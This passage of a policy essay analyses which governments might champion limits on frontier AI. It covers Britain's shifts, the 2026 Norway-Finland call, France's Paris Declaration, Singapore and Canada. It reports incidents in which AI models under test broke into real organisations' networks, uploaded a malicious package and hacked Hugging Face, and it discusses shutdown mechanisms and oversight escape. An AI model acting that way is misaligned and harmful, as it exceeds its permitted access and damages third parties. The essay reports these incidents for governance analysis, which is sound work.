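The issue's attributes do not explain the first. Frontier AI was at least as dangerous in February 2025 as it had been at Bletchley, and the models were more capable. The attributes explain the second somewhat better. By September 2026 AI systems had broken into real computer networks during tests. Burnham told the committee that the national cybersecurity center had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had probably helped in an attack on the ministry that pays pensions and benefits. These harms are visible and recent, but nobody was maimed, and the link from developers to victims runs through criminals. Burnham had also made his G20 promise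 two months before the attack on the ministry.

A change of party doesn't explain the United Kingdom's shifts well. Labour came in promising more regulation than the Conservatives, kept the institute, and became cautious seven months later under the same prime minister. The change of leader in July 2026 does explain the second shift well. This matches Norway, where the government in office mattered more than the country's traditions. But Burnham said the decision to speak came from the institute and from conversations with the companies and other leaders, and he credited Sunak with founding the institute. If he is right, Sunak may have helped a future champion most by leaving behind officials who knew enough to alarm his successors. We can't tell whether Starmer would have responded to the same letter in the same way.

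Economic hopes explain why Britain has never proposed a limit under three prime ministers from two parties. Sunak wanted to encourage innovation, Starmer's government published a plan for AI-led growth in January 2025, and Burnham told the committee that AI would bring huge gains in health and productivity. But these hopes were present throughout, so they don't explain either turn well. At most, they account for some of the change in tone in early 2025, since the growth plan came out a week before Donald Trump returned to office.

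Relations with Washington best explain Britain's first change of course. In 2023 the Biden administration sent its vice president to Bletchley and set up its own counterpart to Britain's institute. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and within four weeks Britain had joined the United States in declining the Paris statement and had removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. The government's denial of a link deserves some weight, and its objection to the Paris text was reasonable on its own terms. The delay to the bill is harder to explain by relations with Washington.

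The American position explains the second turn less well, because Burnham announced his plan while the White House still opposed global governance of AI. But he was careful to describe his four principles as a start on "global guardrails" and to credit the word to Trump, and none of the principles yet requires the United States to stop doing anything. Britain has shown that it will raise the subject without American approval, but it is still unclear whether it would press a demand that Washington had refused.

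## Norway and Finland: the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI

Burnham's government has promised a compact on AI but has not yet written one, whereas Norway and Finland began with a text. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which they and twenty other leaders had signed. The leaders asked for mandatory testing of the most capable models, common standards and perhaps a new international institution. They did not ask for a cap, pause or ban on any kind of AI development.

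Neither Norway nor Finland is home to a leading AI developer, so both could call for control of frontier AI with little risk to their own companies. Støre also knew how a small country can start a treaty, since he had been the foreign minister behind the ban on cluster munitions.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The call followed several incidents in which AI systems broke into computers belonging to real organizations. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had done this during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence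 race* (Aguirre, 2026) singles out another case, in which AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

These incidents only partly fit Keck and Sikkink's criteria. The causal chain was very short. A company started a test, and its software broke into someone else's computers, with no terrorist or criminal in between to blame. But the victims were organizations, and nobody is known to have suffered bodily harm.

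Warnings from inside the industry also became blunter. In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to wipe out humanity within the next decade. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow development down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also issued warnings. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) lists these statements alongside an interview with Støre, published on 16 September. In the interview, Støre explained why he had started calling other governments. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced.

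### Recruiting the leaders

Støre told the interviewer that he was in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response and was ready to discuss it at the United Nations the following week. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes his contact with Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister. Støre texted Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Støre later spent a day in Ottawa with Carney, who had proposed a global body for "technology stability".

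Støre had already named control as something governments had to think about, alongside knowledge, opportunities and research, in an earlier speech in Oslo (Regjeringen.no, *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*). The speech shows a prior interest, but many heads of government were giving speeches about AI, and few went on to write to their colleagues about it.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Finnish version of the joint announcement, gives the official reasons for the call. Stubb wanted people to be in control during a change that would affect politics, the economy, security and science. Støre said that the most advanced models could create significant security risks and that managing them required political action. The announcement also cites recent warnings from researchers and the heads of the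 largest American AI companies, and the UN secretary-general's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity.

Neither that announcement nor the call mentions a campaigning organization. In the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, NGOs collected the evidence that governments used. Here the evidence came largely from the companies, which reported break-ins by their own models, and from their executives and employees. Campaigners may have had influence that governments did not acknowledge, and the appeal by AI workers was a kind of campaign. Still, on the public evidence, this is a case of state sponsorship with little of the partnership between governments and NGOs that Bolton and Nash describe.

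### What the call asks for

The full text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three requests, each addressed to a different group.

The leaders first want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, which should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since only a government can require it and the leaders do not promise to legislate. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Jakarta Post, said the signatories were urging "binding" measures, but the call does not use that word.

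Testing before deployment would also fail to address part of what worried the leaders. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, so requiring more tests would not have prevented them, although requiring properly sealed test conditions might have. Before offering a model to customers, a company can also use it internally, including to build the next one.

In their second request, the leaders ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. This fits the summer's events better, because the public learned of most of the break-ins only when companies chose to disclose them. In the same request, the leaders call for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This probably helped recruit governments such as Kenya's and Kazakhstan's, which cannot test frontier models and would otherwise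 have gained little from signing.

The third request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a test can detect, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the call, states would meet about a model that already existed, whereas a cap would require the developer to stop once its model reached the threshold. The leaders do not specify which abilities would count, who would measure them, or what states would have to do once they met.

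In a summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB, reproduced in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), this passage is tougher. There, the institution summons states that cross the thresholds, as if they had broken a rule, whereas in the English text the thresholds are only a reason to meet. The request is compatible with limits on frontier AI, because an institution with power to set and verify standards could later administer a real cap. But a UN member could satisfy the request by taking part in a discussion and deciding against an institution.

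Støre came closer to calling for a limit in his own remarks than in the text he signed. He said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that allows people to keep control, which, taken literally, means slowing down whenever control falls behind. Stubb seemed less inclined to slow development. In the Norwegian announcement, as quoted by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, he listed the choices as competing, cooperating and slowing development down, and preferred cooperating. In the Finnish version the last choice is to withdraw, so his apparent rejection of a slowdown may come from the translation.

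### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories differ. The call launched with 22 signatories, including European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and two Finnish leaders, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. They therefore represented 20 countries and the Commission. Aguirre counts 22 countries, apparently one for each leader. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so either another country had joined overnight or the count included Finland twice. By 2 November the total was about 30 countries, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

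Eight of the first 20 countries to sign belong to the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 12 were Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Türkiye, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Presidents or prime ministers signed for most countries, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. The Emirates are investing heavily in data centers for AI, so their signature suggests that governments did not read the call as a demand to build less.

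Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. The call began without the two leading AI powers or the two European countries with the best-known AI laboratories, Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris. Britain and France each had their own project, so their absence need not mean that they disagreed, but the American absence did reflect disagreement. China was less hostile. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

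Norway and Finland recruited quickly. On 16 September, Støre spoke of contacting colleagues, and five days later he had the support of 20 countries. Canada had needed months of meetings to gather support for a landmine ban. The difference may reflect how worried leaders were about AI, but it also reflects how little the call required of them. No signatory had to change a law, destroy a stockpile or attend a conference.

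### The week at the United Nations

The launch coincided with the opening of the General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders, where AI was already a main subject. On the same Monday, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed group of experts, warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The panel had already warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a UN timeline on un.dk.

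On Tuesday António Guterres, in his last address to the assembled leaders as secretary-general, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, which is closer to a limit than anything in the Norwegian-Finnish text. In the same forum, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On Wednesday 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Delangue was the closest the issue had to a landmine survivor addressing diplomats, because AI agents had attacked his company no more than two or three months earlier. But he runs an AI business, and the harm he could describe was to a network.

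The executives asked governments for roughly what the leaders had asked of companies and governments two days earlier. Brakel (2026) writes in *We must pressure AI companies* that Amodei and Altman also proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. Tobacco companies never welcomed their regulators in this way. Agreement between the leaders and the executives makes testing rules easier to obtain, but it does not show how the companies would respond to a cap on what they may build. Some people doubt the executives' motives, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, for which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen write, has carried the argument that warnings of catastrophe benefit AI companies by making their products seem powerful.

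### Incidents, warnings or the calendar?

Part of this case fits issue-attribute theory. Until 2026, people who feared frontier AI had few real events to cite. Then AI systems attacked identifiable organizations and, as the theory predicts, two new sponsors appeared within weeks, with a text that cited systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

Keck and Sikkink, however, expected networks to form around injuries to vulnerable people, and a hacked technology company attracts little sympathy. If the incidents mattered, it was probably because they were evidence that the companies could lose control of their models, which made a larger danger easier to believe in. In that case, leaders would have acted more out of fear for their own countries than sympathy for a victim, as governments may have done with tuberculosis.

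In the interview that Digi.no published, Støre said he was struck that three company heads were warning about developments in their own businesses. He did not mention the break-ins. Yet warnings alone can't explain his decision either, because neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor the UN panel's June warning had prompted a Norwegian initiative. Something changed between June and September, but the break-ins and the executives' new warnings came too close together to separate their effects, and the break-ins may well have caused the warnings.

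The case of autonomous weapons counts against the view that issue attributes explain which issues sponsors choose. Those weapons are much closer to killing identifiable people than frontier models are, and press reports had already linked some of them to civilian deaths in Ukraine. Støre has been prime minister since 2021, but Norway was not one of the seven governments that led the push for negotiations at the CCW. He instead organized leaders around frontier AI, which had no casualties. Norway's border with Russia may explain part of this, because limits on weapons would weaken the defenses of a country that fears an invasion, while testing rules for American software would not.

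Political opportunity explains the date of the call better than the initiative behind it. Heads of government meet in New York every September, which gave Støre an audience and a deadline but doesn't explain why he acted in 2026. American reluctance left room for other countries to lead, much as the end of the Cold War had done for the sponsors of the landmine ban. Støre made this argument himself, contrasting leaders who "step forward" with an American president who cared only about beating China. But Washington had been reluctant since January 2025, so its reluctance doesn't explain the year either.

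The two sponsors' influence is harder to judge than in the landmine case. When Axworthy issued his invitation, no other government had offered one in five months. But in September 2026, France was pressing the Security Council to take up AI, Carney was proposing a new body and Burnham was promising a global agreement. If Støre had sent no messages, some other joint text would probably have appeared that autumn, though perhaps without Kenya or Kazakhstan.

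### From October to December

On the evening of the launch, NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal could change. He conceded the point and said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because frontier research was concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. The steps made public since then have been modest.

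*Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that by 12 October the Norwegian government had begun work on a new strategy for AI and AI safety and had met experts to collect ideas, including some for following up the call. At the start of November, Norway asked the European Union to focus on concrete results. On 6 November, Micaelsen told Nordic and Baltic ministers in Copenhagen that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority when it chairs their cooperation on digital policy in 2027. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) adds that the ministry intends to use the year to follow up the call.

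The chairmanship guarantees a series of meetings, and the region's governments trust each other enough to agree on common tests or share incident reports. But the region has few new supporters to offer, since only Sweden and Lithuania, of the eight Nordic and Baltic states, were missing from the original list. Digital ministers also rarely have the authority to negotiate a treaty or quarrel with Washington, which are jobs for foreign ministers and heads of government.

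Micaelsen signed the joint statement with Britain six days later. Under the Cabinet Office text, the two countries' AI institutes are to share testing practices and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems, but the text creates no legal obligations. It also commits both governments to explore faster cooperation on computing infrastructure and the joint development of military AI. Those commitments would be awkward for a government preparing to ask for a cap, although wanting both safety tests and more computers is not contradictory.

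Finland has joined initiatives led by others. On 9 November it joined a declaration in Paris whose supporters promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Stubb took part by video, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). On 1 December EU ministers responded to a new warning from Anthropic by calling for a global pact on AI safety, according to BriefTea's summary, *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*. The summary does not connect their demand with the September call.

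Ten weeks after the launch, neither sponsor appears to have announced a conference, a draft agreement or a deadline. It is early for a draft, but ten weeks is enough time to issue a conference invitation by the standard Norway set with cluster munitions.

### The campaigners' criticism

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the call and asked for much more. Aguirre, its president, listed four measures that every country should adopt at once:

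- licenses that companies must obtain before they develop a system and again before they release it
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI systems that improve themselves
- exclusion from the national market of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

The halt would limit frontier AI, and so would a license if regulators refused it often enough. The call contains none of the four measures, though the signatories could carry out some of them without American consent. Canada or Spain can't halt research in California, but either could refuse to let a company sell within its borders, and the European Union is a large enough market for that threat to matter. A small country acting alone would mostly deprive its own citizens of useful software. That gives each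 country a reason to hesitate, but it is also a good reason for about 30 of them to act together.

Brakel, the institute's director of policy, replied to the call on 28 September. He described the proposals for inspectors and an international institution as "excellent first steps" but said governments must not shield companies from liability in return. He also wanted states to press companies to limit self-improving AI until researchers had made it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. He wanted states to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, too. Brakel was too generous in claiming that heads of state had now recognized for the first time that companies could not manage the risks alone, because Rishi Sunak said nearly the same in 2023.

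Asking for little can be reasonably defended. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the number of supporters fell each time the demand became more specific. A September call for a halt might have attracted five signatures instead of 22, and Trump would still have rejected it. The headline of Urke's article in Norway quotes another worry, that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology. Governments that have never tested frontier models may be wise to learn how to test them before deciding what to forbid. This defense weakens with each month that the sponsors do not raise their demand.

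### Norway and Finland on the test of championship

The two governments fail the first part of the test because they name no limit. They also gathered signatures rather than convening states to negotiate, although Norway's chairmanship may partly make up for this in 2027. They did recruit about ten more countries in six weeks, but to support oversight rather than a limit.

Norway and Finland have pointed to a forum without choosing one. The General Assembly decides by majority vote and could set up an institution over American objections, as it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty over those of Iran, North Korea and Syria. A resolution there would be a natural next step, but there is no sign yet that either government has drafted one. Norway deserves some credit for persisting with the subject after Trump rejected international governance of AI the day after the launch, but the text asks so little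 of the United States that Washington has not had to put pressure on Norway over it.

The 2026 call sets no deadline, so the leaders who signed it can leave "capability thresholds" undefined for as long as they like. Norway's Oslo Declaration on cluster munitions was also vague, but it set a deadline, so governments had to agree on what its terms meant or publicly admit failure.

The last part of the test is whether a government accepts the limit itself. The call's text sets no limit, so neither government has one to accept yet. A cap on frontier models would not close a laboratory in Oslo or Helsinki, but it would presumably reduce the value of the shares that the Norwegian state's oil fund owns in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

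## France, Singapore and other governments that have proposed rules

Norway and Finland addressed their September call to AI companies but did not ask the companies to sign it. Seven weeks later France asked companies to sign a declaration, and nine did, alongside nine governments. Singapore has raised the idea of a United Nations treaty, and Canada wants a permanent international board. None of these proposals would cap, pause or forbid any kind of AI development. But more than thirty Canadian MPs and senators want a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI smarter than people at almost everything.

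### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the declaration on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

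The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four research or civil society groups as signatories. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and drops one company, Sakana AI. The remaining companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United Kingdom's signature was a small success for France, because it had refused to sign the statement from Macron's previous AI summit in February 2025.

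The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to build a public repository of testing methods, which would help governments without their own testing institutes.

On accountability, the governments committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. That commitment is only as strong as the national standards, and Britain, for one, still has no law on frontier models. The governments also accepted that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

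The companies' most concrete promise was to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even while they are training it or using it only in-house. This goes further than the September call, which was limited to tests before deployment. The mechanisms make a pause possible, but the declaration does not specify when a company must use them. The companies that made promises in Seoul in 2024 had at least agreed to stop if they could not keep risks below thresholds they chose themselves. The Paris signatories cited those promises but did not add a shared threshold.

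The promise also covers only operations "within their control", which excludes models that companies have published for anyone to download. The developers only acknowledged the risk that people will strip the safeguards from such models.

The section on incidents is the vaguest. The signatories committed in general terms to sharing information and early warnings, but in the specific provisions they only recognized the value of stronger reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This wording doesn't require any company to report anything, so disclosure remains voluntary, as it was for the summer's break-ins.

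### When companies sign beside governments

Under Macron's approach, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration themselves, which extended its promises to their laboratories in California. France could not have achieved this by law, because French regulators have no power over what the companies do inside those laboratories. The US government did not want to use its power over them, and a treaty among the nine governments would not have covered them. The companies also know which tests are practical, and they hold most of the evidence about their own models.

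The companies' participation probably led to softer wording in Paris. In September the leaders called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. In Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access today could keep that promise without changing anything. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, and nothing suggests that they had become less worried in between. However, France had not signed the September call and may have wanted milder wording regardless of the companies.

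Google and Meta faced no obvious penalty for not signing the declaration. If the promises became expensive to keep, the signatories would bear a cost that these two competitors avoided, so they have a reason to keep the promises cheap. They can also cite the declaration later as evidence that governments don't need to legislate. Tobacco campaigners refused to work with cigarette companies, and no government asked those companies to sign the tobacco treaty. Refusing to work with AI companies is harder because governments have few other sources of information about unreleased models.

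CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration cannot be enforced, according to Stanciuc. That is true, but critics can still hold the companies to it, as they held British officials to their claims about cluster munitions. The promise of "appropriate" evaluation is too vague to check, but the shutdown promise is specific enough. Journalists and legislators can ask each of the nine companies whether it has a shutdown mechanism and whether anyone outside the company has tested it.

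At about the same time, France led a separate declaration on protecting children from AI. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed it. France's other text had far fewer supporters. Issue-attribute theorists would predict this difference, since children are the clearest example of innocent victims. The comparison isn't clean, because the declaration on children may have asked less of governments, or France may have spent longer recruiting for it. But there was also an appeal at the forum for children never to be exposed to untested AI models. Taken literally, that would be a stricter rule than any the nine governments and nine companies accepted for the population as a whole.

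### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked states at the UN General Assembly on 26 September to explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026). This is weaker than Garekar's headline, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, because a government can explore an idea without supporting it. In his own address, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye made a similar call for a common international legal framework for AI.

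A framework convention is a treaty in which states settle general matters first and leave the difficult obligations for later. They agree on an aim, some principles and a duty to report, and set up a secretariat and a regular conference. They then negotiate protocols with specific rules, and each state decides separately whether to join each one. For example, the 1985 convention on the ozone layer didn't require states to cut any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added mandatory cuts two and a half years later.

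The arrangement attracts reluctant governments because it requires little of them, but for the same reason it may never limit the states that matter most. The United States joined the UN climate convention of 1992 but never joined the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for rich countries. The climate talks were also slow, taking seven years from the General Assembly's decision to start negotiations, in December 1990, to the adoption of the Kyoto targets. At that pace, an AI convention mandated this month would have its first binding limits in December 2033.

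In Garekar's account, Balakrishnan did not name a forum for the negotiations. The obvious forum is a committee set up by the General Assembly, which is how states wrote the climate convention. The Assembly can create such a committee by vote, so neither the United States nor China could veto it. States would then have to choose the committee's voting rule. For the cybercrime convention of 2024, they allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

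Sponsors would also need to consider the convention's voting rule, because it would govern any later protocol that set a limit. Members of the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule and still take their main decisions by consensus. If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten controls on chemicals it already covers. An AI convention that relied on consensus would give campaigners an annual conference with much the same problem as the CCW.

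Balakrishnan explicitly said that a convention should not be used to stop development. "It is too late to call for a halt", he said, citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the financial incentives of the companies that already have frontier models. These are good reasons to expect a halt to fail, at least for now. But both obstacles were there from the start and either could weaken, so they don't show that it is too late. He also said that the genie was out of the bottle. That is true of existing models, but a cap would apply to more capable models that companies have not built yet.

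His own proposals would face the same rivalry and incentives if they had any force. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment and "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do", but assured his audience that rules would not slow anyone down. If a model can fail a test, the test must sometimes delay its developer. He avoided saying so, which is not surprising given that Singapore is a small trading state with close ties to both Washington and Beijing.

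Balakrishnan also suggested an institution that might borrow functions from the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The choice matters for limits because the nuclear agency has inspectors who check whether states keep their promises, while a body that only sets standards could not enforce a cap.

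### Canada's stability board

Canada has signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration, and Prime Minister Mark Carney also wants a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, including the United States and China. It is not based on a treaty and its standards are not legally binding, but national regulators put many of them into law. If Carney wants the same model for AI, the board could start work quickly, and its influence would depend on whether governments chose to follow its advice.

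Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed the idea with foreign colleagues, including members of the G7 (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, he told journalists that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Canada was therefore still pressing for it more than two months after President Trump rejected international governance of AI. It does not appear to have published a draft charter or a date for a founding meeting.

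Solomon has been less definite about the danger itself. Asked at a Montreal conference on 16 September whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously". The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) notes that he then pointed to Canada's AI Safety Institute, which had received $50 million in the national AI strategy. A week later, reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort. According to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026), he answered by citing domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots, and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work.

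Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to develop AI that is trustworthy by design, with up to $300 million in combined funding from Canada and Germany. The research does not restrict what anyone else builds, but it could one day make a limit easier to accept. Chemical companies dropped much of their resistance to controls on ozone-destroying chemicals once they expected to have substitutes to sell, and a safe alternative to today's frontier models might have a similar effect. But if LawZero takes many years to succeed, the money may mainly let a government show that it is acting without having to oppose anyone.

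### The Canadian campaign for a ban

In its *Campaign Statement*, the campaign group ControlAI asks the Canadian government to seek an international ban on building superintelligent AI, with checks on compliance. More than 30 MPs and senators backed the campaign when it began in 2026, days before the government released its AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

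The supporters come from across Canadian politics. They include four Conservative MPs and the Liberals Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, the last two former environment ministers. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party with about twenty seats, so his endorsement probably accounts for most of the total. The thirty-odd supporters make up only about 7% of the two chambers. ControlAI says its staff briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in a little over nine months, so most of those briefed had not signed by the launch.

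A witness before a Canadian House of Commons committee made a fuller version of the demand, asking the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating a prohibition on it, and prevent its development in Canada. The witness said the agreement should also restrict precursors such as recursive self-improvement. This proposal is much closer to Canada's 1996 position on landmines than anything the government has said about AI, because it would forbid something specific and Canada would accept the rule at home before other countries did.

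The Canadian government does not appear to have replied to the campaign directly, but its ministers' actions since then suggest that they are not persuaded. Solomon avoided the question about existential risk, and the two international texts that Canada signed contain no prohibition. A formal request from Norway's parliament in 2001 achieved little by itself on cluster munitions, and the Canadian campaigners do not yet have even a parliamentary vote.

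They also face a problem of definition that landmine campaigners did not. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that an American executive order of 29 September defines "super intelligence" as everything the term "artificial intelligence" covers. The United States has pressed other governments to adopt the new name. If they do, a treaty against superintelligence would seem to forbid all AI, including spam filters, and diplomats would need another word for the systems they meant to ban.

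ControlAI defines superintelligent systems by what they could do, such as escape human oversight. Nobody can confirm that a system has this ability until the system exists, and by then a ban on developing it would have failed. Negotiators would therefore have to ban something they could observe earlier, such as using AI to improve AI without human involvement, or training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. The witness's proposal on precursors takes a similar approach, though it leaves open how inspectors would recognize them.

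### Has any government proposed a ban, a cap or a pause?

None of the governments that have led diplomacy on frontier AI, from the Bletchley summit onward, appears to have proposed a cap, moratorium or prohibition. A less prominent government may have called for one in a little-noticed speech, but that alone would not make it a champion. A government that had invited other states to negotiate a ban would be hard to overlook.

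A few officials and governments have come close. António Guterres spoke of "responsible pacing" and Volker Türk wanted companies to limit self-improving AI, but both work for the United Nations and represent no state. Jonas Gahr Støre said that development should go no faster than people's ability to control it, but then signed a text without that condition. The European Union forbids some uses of AI, such as social scoring, however capable the model is. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. It acted over privacy and did not ask other countries to do the same, but it showed that one government can keep a leading model off its own market.

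| Part of the test | France | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific limit | No | No, and argued against a halt | No |
| Convenes states to work on it | Convened states and companies on safety | No | In talks on a board |
| Recruits new supporters | For oversight, not a limit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chooses a forum where it can pass | No limit to pass | Suggested a UN treaty | No limit to pass |
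| Persists after a great power objects | Partly | Untested | Partly |
| Accepts the limit itself | No | No | No |

Türkiye would score no higher than Singapore, since Erdoğan's call was also part of a speech. Of the four governments, France has convened the most meetings, and Canada has probably been the most persistent. Solomon's board and Singapore's convention could both administer limits if somebody later proposed them, so both ideas have more potential than their scores suggest.

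The number of projects may be an obstacle. Britain is promoting a compact, France a declaration, Singapore a convention and Canada a board, while Norway and Finland want to explore an institution. Each government has a reason to prefer its own, and a great power that dislikes all of them can encourage whichever is weakest. Countries that have signed more than one text could help solve this. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have signed both of the autumn's main texts. The core group for cluster munitions had only seven members, so these five could form one too if they agreed on a single project, though at present they would be promoting rules on testing and reporting.

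## What would lead a government to champion limits on frontier AI

Several governments are competing to lead on AI safety, but none of them has asked for a cap, a pause or a ban. In a way, it is more surprising that governments ever sponsor limits on anything, since the sponsor pays for the conferences and annoys its allies while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Research on the landmine and cluster munition treaties suggests why some governments do it anyway. Canada and Norway allow a rough test of those explanations, because each has sponsored some causes and passed over or dropped others.

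### Praise as a motive

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in a 1998 article that a new norm spreads slowly until about a third of states accept it, then spreads fast in a "cascade" as governments copy their peers and try to avoid criticism. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions took off before reaching that threshold, and for a different reason. NGOs praised the governments that moved first, and governments moved partly because they wanted a reputation for leadership.

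The early numbers fit Petrova's account. When Lloyd Axworthy issued Canada's invitation in 1996, about 50 governments had publicly endorsed a landmine ban, fewer than the roughly 62 that made up a third of the UN's members. In 2007, 46 governments endorsed the Oslo Declaration on cluster munitions, when a third of the members was about 64.

Petrova's bolder claim, in *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, is that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it. Scholars usually say that a norm succeeds because great powers back it or despite their opposition. In her account, American refusal gave other governments a chance to stand out. NGOs drew attention to the obstruction and encouraged governments to compete to lead. This appealed especially to African and Latin American governments, which wanted to show their independence and raise their standing. Petrova considers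 the support of developing countries crucial, whereas most accounts credit countries like Canada and Norway. The landmine talks partly support her view, since a South African chaired them and African delegations helped defeat the exceptions the United States sought.

It is hard to show that a treaty succeeded because of opposition rather than despite it. Autonomous weapons fit the theory poorly. The United States and Russia oppose a treaty, campaigners publicize that opposition, and 163 governments voted for negotiations, yet none has offered to lead negotiations outside the CCW. Perhaps opposition helps only when it is mild. The great powers made little effort to stop the landmine ban, so governments risked little by defying them.

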